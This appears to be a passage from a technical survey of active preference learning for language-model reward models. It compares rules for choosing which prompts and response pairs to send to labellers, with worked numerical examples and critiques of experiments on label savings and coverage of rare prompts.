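The table below lists the data used for the four rules that were tested on language models. Two confidence-based scores do not have their own rows. Ensemble disagreement appears in these experiments only as BatchBALD, and the plain ellipsoid score appears only as a baseline.

| Rule | Preference data | Models | Source of labels | Test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
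| Fisher information | Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data | Gemma 2B and 7B, Llama 3 8B | Another reward model | 2,000 from the same data |
| Gradient score | Reddit summaries (TLDR) and long answers (WebGPT) | Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2B, Qwen3 4B | Another reward model | 100 from the same data |
| Gap threshold | UltraFeedback | Zephyr 7B | Labels in the dataset | Six public benchmarks |
| Near tie | Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data | Gemma 2 2B with only the reward layer trained | Labels in the dataset | Pairs and prompts held out from the same data |

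Only Ji and colleagues state how many labels their method saves. The others show better results for the same number of labels, by varying amounts. *ActiveDPO* produced the highest average rewards overall, but with one model and dataset it had no clear lead by the last round. The paper predicts that selection methods will perform more alike on larger models and on noisy data, which would limit the savings for the developers who spend the most on labels. The near-tie rule was the most accurate of six methods over 50 random splits of the data. It also beat the other five when its reward models picked the best of eight responses, but its lead over D-optimality was small and some of the confidence intervals included no improvement.

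Three of the four experiments took their test prompts from the same source as the training prompts. They show that a selection rule can speed up learning on a given mix of prompts, but they don't show whether it does so on other mixes. The *ActiveDPO* test has another weakness. The reward model that supplied the labels also scored the results, so a policy that learned that model's quirks would score higher for it.

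The threshold method is the exception, because Ji and colleagues tested it on benchmarks unrelated to the training prompts, including TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods. An earlier version of their work includes results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Gap below which labellers decide | Labels used | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Average of six benchmarks |
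|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0 | 40.4 | 27.9 | 57.3 |
| 1.0 | 16,000 | 48.4 | 20.4 | 58.1 |
| 1.3 | 24,000 | 47.6 | 24.4 | 58.6 |
| 1.5 | 32,000 | 45.5 | 28.5 | 59.0 |
| 1.8 | 43,000 | 43.2 | 29.3 | 58.8 |
| All pairs (ordinary DPO) | 62,000 | 41.9 | 29.7 | 58.7 |

With 32,000 labels, the average is slightly above that of ordinary DPO, which supports the claim that the method needs about half the labels. With 16,000, the average is still close, but it hides a drop in the GSM8K score to more than seven points below its level before any preference training.

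The cause of the drop is hard to establish. At the lowest threshold, the model labelled about 46,000 of the 62,000 pairs, so the drop could come from requesting fewer labels or from training on the model's own mistakes. Ji and colleagues suspect overfitting. They also report that GSM8K scores were unstable during training, so differences of a point or two mean little, but the drop at 16,000 labels is much larger. The result concerns the policy, since DPO trains no separate reward model. Still, of these four experiments, this one comes closest to testing unfamiliar prompts, and the worst result came from the run that requested the fewest labels.

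The comparison with unselected labels is also less favourable than the averages suggest. Ji and colleagues tested an ordinary DPO model partway through training, after 35,700 labels. The threshold model, with 32,000 labels, scored 0.4 points higher on average, but the whole lead came from TruthfulQA. On the other five benchmarks, the DPO model scored about 0.3 points higher on average.

### How far the labels spread

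None of these experiments includes separate accuracy results for rare types of prompt, but the formulas suggest roughly what to expect. Suppose a pool of 10,000 prompts contains 100 legal ones, and the features place legal comparisons in one direction and all the others in a second. Random selection would give legal prompts about 1% of the labels. A rule based on the ellipsoid score would alternate between the two directions and give them about half. The odd prompt in Das and colleagues' proof benefited in the same way. The rule would also give about half the labels to 100 prompts of garbled text if the features separated them in this way.

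Selection can only spread across the prompts in the pool, and in practice it often covers only a sample of them. Shen and colleagues drew 500 prompts at random before each round, and *ActiveDPO* drew 1,000. A type of prompt that makes up one in a thousand of the pool would be missing from about 61% of the samples of 500, so the selection rule could not choose it in those rounds.

The features also limit which comparisons the rule can identify as uncertain. In the earlier example with nine labels along the first feature, an ordinary comparison scored 0.32. If the language model represents a legal comparison almost identically, as (0.99, 0.14), it scores 0.34. The rule then gives the legal comparison a low uncertainty score, even though the question may look very different to a lawyer. Shen and colleagues note that their method depends on informative features. Their features come from the last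 hidden layer of a small network. That layer has 64 units, which allow at most 64 independent directions, and it has been trained only on the labels collected so far.

Subtracting one response's features from the other's makes this harder still, because any part of the features that depends only on the prompt is the same for both responses and cancels out of z. If a tax question and a request for a poem each come with one long response and one short one, the two comparisons can look alike even when the features perfectly separate tax questions from requests for poems. The rules in this section therefore spread labels across the ways responses differ, and across prompt types only where those differences vary with prompt type. A developer can check this before paying for any labels by sorting a few hundred prompts by type, computing the feature differences and seeing whether the rare types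 score higher than the common ones.

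## Choosing response pairs by their effect on the policy

A reward model's uncertainty about a response does not always affect users. If the response is almost certainly worse than another candidate, the policy will not give it, so learning exactly how bad it is would not change what users see. Policy-directed selection therefore collects labels only for pairs whose reward difference could change which response the policy gives. It can need fewer labels than the uncertainty rules, but it deliberately leaves parts of the reward model untrained.

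### Learning only what separates good policies

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with a robot that collects food for a person in a small grid. The robot can make four moves, doesn't know which foods the person likes, and can ask for a rating of any of four items. Only two routes could be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so ratings of those two items cannot affect the choice of route. The robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn.

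Their method, IDRL, starts from a probability distribution over reward functions. It draws several reward functions from this distribution and trains a policy on each, so that every policy in the resulting set would be best if its own reward function were correct. Let G(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect to earn, which is uncertain because the rewards are. IDRL first finds the two policies π₁ and π₂ with the largest

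H[G(π₁) − G(π₂)],

where H is entropy, as before. It then asks the question q with the largest

I(G(π₁) − G(π₂); answer to q),

where I is the amount by which the answer should reduce that entropy. The method looks at the difference in reward, rather than asking which policy is best, because two policies that earn almost the same are nearly interchangeable.

In one test, simulated robots had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, and a program rated short clips of their movement. After 20 ratings, a swimming robot trained with IDRL fell short of the best achievable reward by 2.4, compared with 11.8 for random selection. A rule that selected clips to learn about the reward function as a whole did no better than random, with a shortfall of 13.3. It chose clips from the entire corridor, while IDRL chose clips near the starting position until the robot learned to move. On a set of standard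 movement tasks with a neural-network reward model, IDRL learned faster on average but did worse than random selection on a few tasks. In the corridor test, IDRL also took about 40 hours of computation, compared with two or three for the simpler rules.

IDRL found better policies without necessarily learning a more accurate reward function. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that a method designed for one environment may not be the best way to train a reward model that has to generalise. They suggest designing for a distribution of environments instead. For a language model, the equivalent is a distribution of prompts.

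Suppose 99% of prompts are of a common type and 1% are of a rare type. The difference in reward between two policies is then 0.99 times their difference on the common type plus 0.01 times their difference on the rare type. If the two differences are independent and equally hard to estimate, and the variance of each estimate falls in proportion to the number of labels, the overall difference is estimated best when the rare type gets 1% of the labels. A type missing from the distribution would get none. Random selection would also give the rare type 1%, whereas the ellipsoid score in the previous section gave about half the labels to a distinct type of that size.

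The outcome therefore depends on which distribution the developer supplies. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal et al., 2024) makes that choice explicit. For each possible question and answer, its selection rule measures how similarly pairs of reward functions that would still be plausible behave. The rule then selects the question expected to produce the most agreement. One version measures agreement on a set of comparisons meant to represent the setting where the reward function will be used, even if people can only answer questions from another setting. For example, people find it easier to compare two paragraphs than two scientific articles, but a developer may want a reward model that can judge articles.

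The rule ignores differences between reward functions that would not affect behaviour in the target setting. In tests that included a simulated assistive robot and a language task, rewards learned with it transferred to new settings up to 85% better than those learned with plain information gain. Like EPIG, it needs examples of the intended use, so it does not help with prompts that nobody anticipated.

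### Double Thompson sampling

Training a new language model for every plausible reward function would cost far too much. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, avoid this by looking for the best response to one prompt at a time. They use double Thompson sampling, which works as follows:

1. A language model writes N responses to a prompt.
2. A program draws one member of an ensemble of reward models at random and takes the response that this member scores highest.
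3. The program draws a member again and takes its highest-scoring response. If this is the same response, it redraws up to K times, and then picks the second response at random.
4. A labeller compares the two responses, and the ensemble trains on the answer.

A response is therefore likely to reach a labeller only if a good share of the ensemble ranks it first. The researchers compared this with infomax, which calculates the preference probability for every pair under each ensemble member and selects the pair whose probabilities vary most. Infomax is closely related to BALD, and it selects pairs without regard to whether either response could be the best.

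Their experiment used prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data. Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, wrote 100 responses to each prompt. The ensemble consisted of ten small networks that shared Gemini Nano's features. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro simulated the labellers, and in each round it compared one pair of responses for each of 32 prompts. It chose randomly according to the Bradley-Terry model, so when shown the same pair twice, it made the same choice only about 62% of the time. To test each method, the researchers used the reward model trained with it to pick the best of 100 responses to each of 2,048 new prompts from the same data. The simulated labeller then compared these picks with ordinary Gemini Nano responses.

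Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many labels to match the performance that random pairs reached with 30,000. It also beat the best method that used a single reward model with no uncertainty estimate. Infomax did very well in the early rounds but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept collecting information about responses that earlier labels had shown to be poor.

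The tenfold saving comes entirely from the choice of responses, because every method drew its prompts uniformly from the same pool. The saving was measured only on prompts similar to those used in training, since the training and test prompts came from the same dataset.

### A prompt with three candidates

Suppose an ensemble of four reward models scores three responses to one prompt.

| Ensemble member | A | B | C | Best response | Chance that A beats B | Chance that B beats C |
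|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.2 | −2.0 | B | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 | A | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.5 | B | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.8 | −1.0 | A | 0.55 | 0.94 |

Infomax selects B and C because the variance of the four probabilities is highest for that pair, at about 0.049, compared with 0.046 for A and C and 0.003 for A and B. Double Thompson sampling selects A and B, because two members rank A first, two rank B first, and none ranks C first. With K set to 30, as in the experiment, the chance of reaching the random fallback is about one in a billion.

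If these three responses are the only ones that matter, the policy gains nothing from more information about C, because every member already scores A and B higher. But comparing A with B, as double Thompson sampling does, would also help little. It would yield about 0.007 bits of information, compared with 0.17 bits for B against C, and choosing wrongly between A and B would lose at most 0.2 points of reward. IDRL is designed to avoid such comparisons, since its first step looks for policies whose rewards might differ a lot. Double Thompson sampling takes into account only which response might win, not how large the difference might be.

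Not knowing C's true score can start to matter when the candidates change. Suppose a developer stops collecting labels and then introduces a length limit that rules out A and B. The remaining candidates are C and a new response, D, which all four members score at 0.5. Members 2 and 3 score C above D, and members 1 and 4 score it below. C's average score is 0.05, so the reward model picks D. If C's true score is 1.6, the user gets the worse response because the developer never collected labels on C.

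The same problem can arise on a different prompt. C's score may be uncertain because of its blunt tone, and some other prompt may call for a blunt answer. If labelling continues, double Thompson sampling will start selecting such responses for labelling as soon as they have a chance of winning. The danger is greatest when labelling ends and the prompts or the policy then change, which could easily happen if a team trains a reward model once and uses it for months.

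### Live users and paid labellers

Whether it is acceptable to show someone a response like C depends on who is judging. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, distinguish paid labellers from users of a chat product that asks them to compare two answers. Unlike the labellers, the users need good answers while they help train the system.

Their method, SEA, picks the first response by Thompson sampling for both live users and paid labellers. For live users, it picks the second in the same way, which amounts to double Thompson sampling. For paid labellers, it picks the response whose comparison with the first has the most uncertain outcome. In the example above, this hybrid rule would pick A or B first and then C. It therefore starts with a likely winner but still collects information about responses that double Thompson sampling ignores.

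Liu and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and a reward model to provide the labels. The policy kept training as labels arrived, and its latest version generated new candidate responses. The policy also trained on preferences predicted by members of the ensemble, but the ensemble itself trained only on real labels. The hybrid rule needed between a fifth and a half as many labels as random pairs to reach the same quality.

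They also directly compared the ways of choosing pairs. Double Thompson sampling gave the best responses during labelling, and choosing the most uncertain pair gave the worst. But the hybrid rule produced the best trained policy, followed by choosing the most uncertain pair and then double Thompson sampling.

This seems to contradict the experiment with Gemini Nano, in which double Thompson sampling beat infomax. A likely explanation is that the two experiments used the labels differently. Dwaracherla and colleagues left the language model unchanged and tested whether the reward model could find the best of 100 responses, so knowledge about the strongest candidates was especially useful. In SEA, each labelled pair also served as a training example for the policy, and a comparison between two similarly good responses provided little information about how to improve it. Liu and colleagues point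 out that keeping the language model fixed also limits the labels to the kinds of response that model writes, however well a rule chooses among them.

The Google DeepMind group has since moved to a policy that improves during labelling. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) started from a nine-billion-parameter language model that wrote 16 responses to each prompt. They used infomax with an ensemble of 100 members to choose the pair, and updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels. For a prompt that asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative, the most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", while the least informative was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

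The paper doesn't explain the return to infomax. One possible reason is that an improving policy writes fewer plainly bad responses, so infomax wastes fewer labels on them.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched ordinary training on 200,000. This tenfold saving reflects two differences, since ordinary training chose pairs at random and also collected all its responses from the starting policy. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving at a million labels, a figure they got by extending fitted curves well beyond their data.

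Using fewer labels can leave rare types of prompt out of the training data, which an average win rate would not reveal. Each prompt in the experiment was unique and received one label, and the prompts came in random order, so using a tenth of the labels meant using a tenth of the prompts. A type that makes up one prompt in 10,000 would appear about 20 times among 200,000 prompts but only about twice among 20,000, with a 14% chance of not appearing at all. More informative response pairs may compensate for this on common types, which still have many examples, but they cannot provide a label for a type that never appears. The 1,000 test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, so the test set would probably contain no examples of a type this rare. The researchers leave the selection of prompts to future work.

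### Comparisons that miss the best response

Concentrating on likely winners can also fail on a single familiar prompt. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) analyse optimistic methods, which favour responses whose rewards are uncertain but might be high. They show that such a method can detect an important uncertainty and still choose comparisons that never reduce it.

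Their first example has three responses, one with a reward of 1 and two with a reward of 0. The method draws both responses for each comparison from its current policy, which starts out choosing among the three at random. With probability 4/9, the first comparison leaves out the best response, so the method has no data on how the two poor responses compare with it. Because the method is optimistic, it treats at least one of the poor responses as potentially much better, and its policy favours them. It then keeps comparing the poor responses with each other, which gives no information about how either compares with the best.

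With probability at least 0.16, this trap keeps the policy far from optimal for e^(r_max/β)/2 rounds, where r_max is the largest reward the method considers possible and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. If r_max/β is 10, that is about 11,000 rounds.

Drawing one of the two responses from a fixed policy, such as the starting model, doesn't always fix this, as Li and Yan's second example shows. The starting model almost always gives a very bad response with a reward of 0, while two rarer responses have rewards of r_max and r_max − 2. Both of the rarer responses beat the bad one nearly every time, so the labels don't show which is better. Comparing the two directly would be much more useful, because the better one would win about 88% of the time.

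Li and Yan propose comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, so that the point of comparison improves along with the policy. They prove that the total reward lost during learning grows more slowly than the number of rounds, and that it no longer depends exponentially on r_max/β. The proof covers a fixed list of responses with no prompts, and they did not test the method on a language model. The proof supports choosing comparisons that resolve the policy's most important uncertainties, but it cannot show how well the result would carry over from one prompt to another.

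### How large should the gap be?

Researchers disagree about how large the gap between the two responses in a pair should be. The near-tie rule in the previous section selects pairs whose winner is in doubt, and Fisher information favours moderate gaps. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, argue for large ones. They collect responses from 30 language models of very different ability and propose two rules for choosing a pair.

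Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws one plausible reward function and takes its highest-scoring response. It then draws another and takes its lowest-scoring response. The random draws add some variety to the pairs.

DeltaUCB makes no random draws. For each response y it calculates an upper and a lower estimate of the reward,

U(y) = r(y) + βσ(y) and L(y) = r(y) − βσ(y),

where r(y) is the ensemble's average score, σ(y) is the standard deviation of its members' scores and β sets the width of the range. Here β has nothing to do with the drift penalty. The rule selects the pair y, y′ with the largest U(y) − L(y′), which is the largest gap that the ensemble considers plausible.

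In the example with three candidates, all four members score C lowest. DRTS would therefore compare C with either A or B, and DeltaUCB would compare it with B. Both rules include C, which double Thompson sampling leaves out, but they include it because its scores are low rather than because its score is uncertain.

Melikidze and colleagues argue that a large gap gives a clear training signal, while a choice between two strong answers is mostly noise. On their benchmarks, both rules did better than double Thompson sampling. They also found that random pairs worked well for training reward models, which suggests that variety matters more than a large gap for that purpose.

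*Less is More* (2025) gives low priority to a pair if even one source of scores shows a small gap between its responses. *HPS* (2025), by contrast, concentrates training on the hardest rejected response, the one with the highest reward, so that the policy learns to separate the best answer from its closest rival. Both methods decide how to train on preferences already collected, so they don't directly show which pairs to send to labellers.

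Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different gaps, one from a separate reward model and the other from the policy's implicit reward. *Less is More* found only a weak correlation between them, and some pairs with a large implicit gap had a strongly negative gap under the separate reward model. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, found that the two measures often contradict each other on the same data. They propose choosing pairs by how far the policy's current gap falls short of the gap it should have, which worked better in their experiments than either measure alone.

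The Bradley-Terry loss helps to explain why. Let p be the probability that the model being trained gives to the first response winning, and p* the true probability. If the first response wins, training pushes the score gap up in proportion to 1 − p. If it loses, training pushes the gap down in proportion to p. The average push is

p*(1 − p) − (1 − p*)p = p* − p.

What a label teaches on average therefore depends on how wrong the model is, and not on the size of the gap alone.

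| Comparison | True probability p* | Model's prediction p | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near tie, not yet learned | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Large gap, not yet learned | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Large gap, already learned | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Large gap, learned the wrong way round | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

A model that has learned nothing yet learns far more from the large gap than from the near tie. The large gap's average push is about twice the random variation between labels, while the near tie's is only about a tenth of that variation. Once the model has learned the large gap, further labels on it mostly match the model's predictions, and smaller gaps become more useful. The very bad response in Li and Yan's second example is an extreme case, because it loses nearly every comparison and a model soon learns to predict this.

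This also suggests why Melikidze and colleagues got good results from pairs whose winner their ensemble could often predict. They used the ensemble only to choose the pairs, then trained new models on the labels. Labels for pairs with a large gap were still useful for training those models, even when the ensemble could already predict them. Dwaracherla and colleagues tested the same ensemble that had chosen the pairs, so labels that confirmed its predictions were much less useful. A team that plans to reuse its labels for later models has more reason to include clear-cut comparisons than one that is improving a single reward model.

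The last row of the table matters most for unfamiliar prompts. On such a prompt, a reward model may confidently rank the responses in the wrong order. Double Thompson sampling would not select a good response that every ensemble member scores too low, and the near-tie rule would skip the pair if its confidence interval were too narrow. DRTS and DeltaUCB could select the pair because the predicted gap is large, and the label would then correct the model sharply. On familiar prompts, favouring large gaps uses many labels to confirm rankings the reward model already gets right. None of these experiments measured how often large-gap pairs expose such mistakes, and the rules can find them only on prompts that someone has already chosen to label.

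## Choosing which prompts to label

Melikidze and colleagues choose only the responses. They work through a whole list of prompts in batches, so a type of prompt that makes up 1% of the list gets about 1% of the labels. Choosing the prompts as well can raise or lower that share. A selection rule may find a rare type that random selection would miss, or skip it until the budget runs out.

### One odd prompt in 10,000

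The strongest argument that active selection helps coverage is Das and colleagues' proof, outlined in the first section, about a pool with one odd prompt. Putting numbers into the example shows why their method, Active Preference Optimization, succeeds and what it depends on.

Each prompt has a better and a worse response, and z is the better response's features minus the worse one's. The 9,999 ordinary prompts have z = (1, 0), and the odd prompt has z = (−0.5, 0.87). The true weights are (9.2, 16.0), which give a reward gap of 9.2 on every prompt. With this gap, a labeller picks the better response 99.99% of the time.

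Suppose random selection draws 100 prompts. There is a 99% chance that all of them are ordinary and a 99% chance that the labeller makes no mistake, so there is a 98% chance of both. The training data is then 100 identical comparisons with the same answer. The proof caps the length of the weight vector at its true value, 18.4, and the best fit within that cap is (18.4, 0), which puts all the weight on the first feature. This reward model ranks the responses to every ordinary prompt correctly. On the odd prompt it predicts a gap of −9.2, so it assigns a 99.99% probability to the wrong response being preferred, and a policy that follows it loses 9.2 points of reward there. Random selection would need about 6,900 labels for an even chance of drawing the odd prompt at least once.

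The active rule uses the design-matrix score, which is high for comparisons in directions that earlier labels have not covered. Both kinds of z have length 1, so all 10,000 prompts tie at the start and the rule almost certainly selects an ordinary one first. In the simpler version of the score, with λ = 1, the ordinary prompts then drop to 0.71 while the odd prompt is at 0.94, so the rule selects the odd prompt second. Two correct labels are enough, because the weights that best fit both point halfway between the two directions, as the true weights do.

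This success depends on updating the scores after each label. The practical version that Das and colleagues tested scores the pool once per batch. If the first batch held 100 prompts, the rule would choose all of them while the scores were still tied, so it would be no more likely than random selection to find the odd prompt.

### If the prompt is missing from the pool

If the odd prompt is removed from the pool, every remaining comparison has z = (1, 0), so the order in which a rule selects them doesn't matter. After 100 correct labels the weights are again (18.4, 0), and the reward model's error on the odd prompt, which users still send, is as large as before.

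More labels would not fix this. With a million labels, the labeller's rare mistakes would show that the first weight is about 9.2 instead of 18.4. But no label gives any information about the second weight, and a small penalty on large weights would keep it at zero. The predicted gap on the odd prompt would then be −4.6, so the reward model would still assign a 99% probability to the wrong response being better.

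However, a different prompt can stand in for the missing one. Suppose the pool contains a single comparison that differs only along the second feature, with z = (0, 1). The active rule would select it by the second query, and after those two labels the reward model would predict a gap of 4.8 in the right direction on the odd prompt, which it was not trained on. The pool needs a comparison that varies in the same way as the missing one, but it can be on a different subject. A developer cannot easily tell which prompts will do this, so adding examples of the missing type is safer.

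### What the guarantee covers

Das and colleagues measure error by

R(T) = max over prompts x of [reward of the best response to x − reward of the policy's response to x],

where T is the number of labels. In the example, random selection leaves R(T) at 9.2, but the average loss over the pool is only 0.0009 points per request. If the odd prompt grew to a tenth of all requests, the average would rise to 0.92.

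*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* criticises this measure for covering only the worst prompt and only the top response. A reward model that ranks the best of three responses first has no error by this measure, even if it ranks the other two in the wrong order. The mistake would show up if the best response later became unavailable, as happened with the length limit in the previous section's example.

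Das and colleagues prove that under their rule R(T) shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T, but this result is weaker than it looks because the bound also grows with √κ, where κ is 1 divided by the smallest label variance that the permitted weights could produce. In the odd-prompt example κ is about 100 million, so the bound exceeds any possible error until the labeller has answered millions of questions. The direct calculation shows that the rule succeeds in this example, but the general bound is too loose to tell us almost anything about it.

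Their experiments are encouraging but do not test rare prompts. In the first, GPT-2 completed film reviews and a sentiment classifier supplied the labels. A reward model trained on an actively chosen 5% of the 5,000 comparisons was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. The second used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data and Gemma 2B. A policy trained with actively selected labels beat one trained with randomly selected labels in 60% of head-to-head comparisons.

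The researchers built the second pool to make careful selection matter. They used another reward model to measure the reward gap in each comparison, and filled 56% of the pool with comparisons that had the smallest gaps, up from about 43% in the source data. They drew the test comparisons from a part of the collection that they had set aside beforehand and not rebalanced. Some of the advantage may therefore come from correcting the mismatch they had created between the pool and the test data, and careful selection might help less with an ordinary pool.

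### Uncertain pairs on varied prompts

With real text, the features are not so tidy, and a batch of the most uncertain comparisons can contain many near copies, often on the same prompt. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, address this with BAL-PM, which adds a reward for variety among the selected prompts to the BALD score. With the settings they used, a candidate's score is

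U(x, y1, y2) + 0.01 × [log D(x) − ψ(n(x) + 1)].

U is the BALD score, which comes from an ensemble of small networks that share the features of a frozen language model. D(x) is twice the distance from prompt x to its 13th nearest neighbour in those features. n(x) is the number of selected prompts within half of D(x) of x, and ψ is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm. The expression in square brackets comes from a standard entropy estimate, so selecting a prompt with a high value makes the selected set more spread out.

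The first nearby prompt added to the batch lowers a candidate's score by 0.01, and the twelfth lowers it by less than 0.001. A prompt whose neighbours are twice as far away gains 0.007. These amounts are small next to BALD's maximum of 0.69 nats, but large enough to separate prompts about which the ensemble is similarly uncertain. The program updates n(x) after every selection, which takes little compute, and retrains the ensemble only once it has labels for the whole batch. Melo and colleagues found that the variety term had the most influence early on and less as the selected prompts filled the space.

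The experiment used summaries of Reddit posts that people had compared for an earlier project. The pool held 92,858 comparisons, and each method selected 320 at a time for 75 rounds. After every round, the researchers measured the log-likelihood that the reward models assigned to the labellers' choices on 50,719 other Reddit comparisons. They also tested the models on 2,284 comparisons of summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The selection pool included none of these news comparisons.

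| Method | Reddit test | News test |
|---|---|---|
| BAL-PM, compared with random selection | 33% fewer labels | 68% fewer labels |
| BALD alone, compared with random selection | No gain | Some gain, but less than BAL-PM as labels accumulated |

In these results, using fewer labels did not make the reward model worse on unfamiliar prompts. All the labels were for Reddit posts, yet the reduction in labels needed was about twice as large on news articles. BALD alone helped on news articles but not on Reddit posts, so a test using only Reddit posts would have missed its benefit. Melo and colleagues do not explain why the benefits were greater on news. Labels on the most uncertain comparisons may correct confident mistakes, which log-likelihood penalizes heavily and which may be more common on news. Log-likelihood depends on both which response the model prefers and how confident it is, so a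 better score does not necessarily mean that the model picks the better summary more often.

BAL-PM needed its variety term on the Reddit data because the pool contained only about 14,000 different posts, with an average of six or seven comparisons each. About 30% of a typical BALD batch consisted of repeats, and BALD's first batch sometimes included the same post more than ten times. BAL-PM's batches contained no repeats for almost all of training. Removing either the variety term or the BALD score from BAL-PM made the results worse, and so did replacing BALD with total uncertainty, which also counts disagreement among labellers.

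The method still saved 31% to 33% of labels when the researchers took the features from models with 70 and 140 billion parameters. With 24,000 labels, it produced a reward model that matched one trained on the entire pool. If the 33% saving applies at that point, random selection would have needed about 36,000 labels, so most of the pool was redundant under either method.

Some of the gain may come from this pool's repeated posts. The experiment did not test a simpler rule that draws comparisons at random but uses every post once before repeating any. The problem that the variety term solves would be smaller in a pool with one comparison per prompt. The count of labels saved also leaves out a validation set of 33,083 comparisons, which the researchers used to decide when to stop training and to choose settings such as the 0.01. Every method had access to this set, so the comparison with random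 selection is fair, but a team starting from nothing would not have the budget for more validation labels than training labels.

The news test covers only a modest change. The articles differ in style from the Reddit posts, but the task was still to summarise a text, and a preference for accurate, concise summaries should carry over. The test gives little evidence about a move from summaries to legal advice or computer code. It is also small, with 2,284 comparisons, so a measured accuracy would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. The error bars on the published curves reflect only differences between five training runs, not the choice of test articles.

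Melo and colleagues acknowledge that BAL-PM could also favour meaningless prompts if the language model scatters them across its feature space instead of grouping them together. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after the example of an agent that is rewarded for novelty and so keeps watching television static. The problem is unlikely with a pool of Reddit posts but much more likely with one scraped from web pages. For future work, Melo and colleagues suggest replacing BALD with a prediction-oriented score such as EPIG. This would reduce the reward for uncertainty about nonsense, but the variety term would still favour meaningless prompts.

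The variety term can also miss a rare type of prompt, because D(x) depends on how close a prompt's neighbours are, not on how common its subject is. Suppose the pool has 100 legal questions that all follow one template. Each has 13 very close neighbours, so its D(x) is low. If the distance to those neighbours is a tenth of what is usual for the pool, the question's score falls by 0.023. Loosely worded personal stories could then rank above the legal questions even if they outnumber them a hundred to one. BAL-PM would select the legal questions if the ensemble disagreed about them, but would probably leave them out if the ensemble were confident, even if it were wrong.

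### Prompts with unpredictable responses

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, propose a rule that needs no ensemble and no reward model. It selects the prompts for which the policy's own responses are least predictable, as measured by their entropy. The program samples N responses y₁ to y_N to a prompt x and calculates

H(x) ≈ −(1/N) Σ log π(y_n|x),

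where π(y_n|x) is the probability that the policy gives response y_n. The researchers used eight samples per prompt. The reasoning is that an unpredictable response shows that the policy is unsure what to do.

High entropy may show only that a prompt has many acceptable answers. The program adds up the log probabilities of all the tokens in a response, so longer responses tend to have higher entropy. If each token contributes one nat, a 300-token poem scores 300. A question answered with a single yes or no can score at most 0.69, even if the policy is guessing and a wrong answer would be dangerous. Selecting high-entropy prompts therefore tends to leave out short factual questions, as well as prompts that the policy answers with a stock reply such as a refusal. An unfamiliar prompt could be selected or left out, depending on whether the policy responds with a long, rambling answer or a stock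 reply.

Muldrew and colleagues tested entropy selection on film reviews and Reddit summaries, using models of about 800 million parameters, GPT-4 as the labeller and nine runs per method. They measured win rates at four label budgets on each dataset. Across these eight tests, entropy selection's win rate ranged from two points below random selection's to two points above it, with standard errors of around one point. A second rule, which selects comparisons with a large gap in implicit reward, did better, leading random selection by as much as six points. They recommend using the gap rule alone because adding entropy brought no consistent improvement.

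They tested a two-stage version. For Reddit, the program ranked 8,192 prompts by entropy and kept the top 2,048, then compared reward gaps and chose 128 for labelling. The first stage excluded three-quarters of the prompts, however informative their response pairs might have been. Oh and colleagues used this kind of two-stage selection in the comparison that showed little or no gain over random selection.

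The entropy rule is still a common baseline, for example in *CoAct* (2026). *CoAct* also credits Muldrew and colleagues with a rule that selects the comparisons whose winner is least certain, but the gap rule in their original paper does the reverse. Results for "preference certainty" in different papers may therefore come from opposite methods.

### Prompts whose responses differ in quality

In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) look for prompts that get both good and bad responses from the policy. They score several responses to each prompt with an existing reward model, then convert the difference in score between each pair of responses into a preference probability p. Preference variance is the average of (p − 0.5)² over all pairs, and it ranges from 0 to 0.25.

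Suppose two of five responses score 3 and the other three score 0. In six of the ten pairs, the scores differ, and the higher-scoring response has a 0.95 probability of being preferred. In the other four, the scores are equal and the probability is 0.5. The preference variance is 0.12. It would be zero if all five responses scored the same. Guo and colleagues give "Are you an AI assistant?" as an example of a low-variance prompt, because the answers hardly differ. Their high-variance example is a request for help with hacking, which the policy sometimes complies with and sometimes refuses.

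The size of a prompt's DPO update is provably at most a constant times the cube root of its preference variance, so a prompt with no variance produces no update. Because of the cube root, this limit falls slowly as variance decreases. A prompt with a variance of 0.001 has a limit only about six times lower than one with the maximum variance. High variance also only allows a large update and does not ensure that one occurs or that it helps.

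In practice the variance is calculated from a reward model that may be wrong, so a second theorem adds an error term. Part of that term is twice the reward model's largest error on any response to the prompt. An error of 0.125 on a single response is enough to add 0.25, the largest value the variance can take, yet it would barely change a prediction, moving an even chance to about 53%. Larger errors are likely on unfamiliar prompts, so a low measured variance there doesn't prove that the model would learn little from a label.

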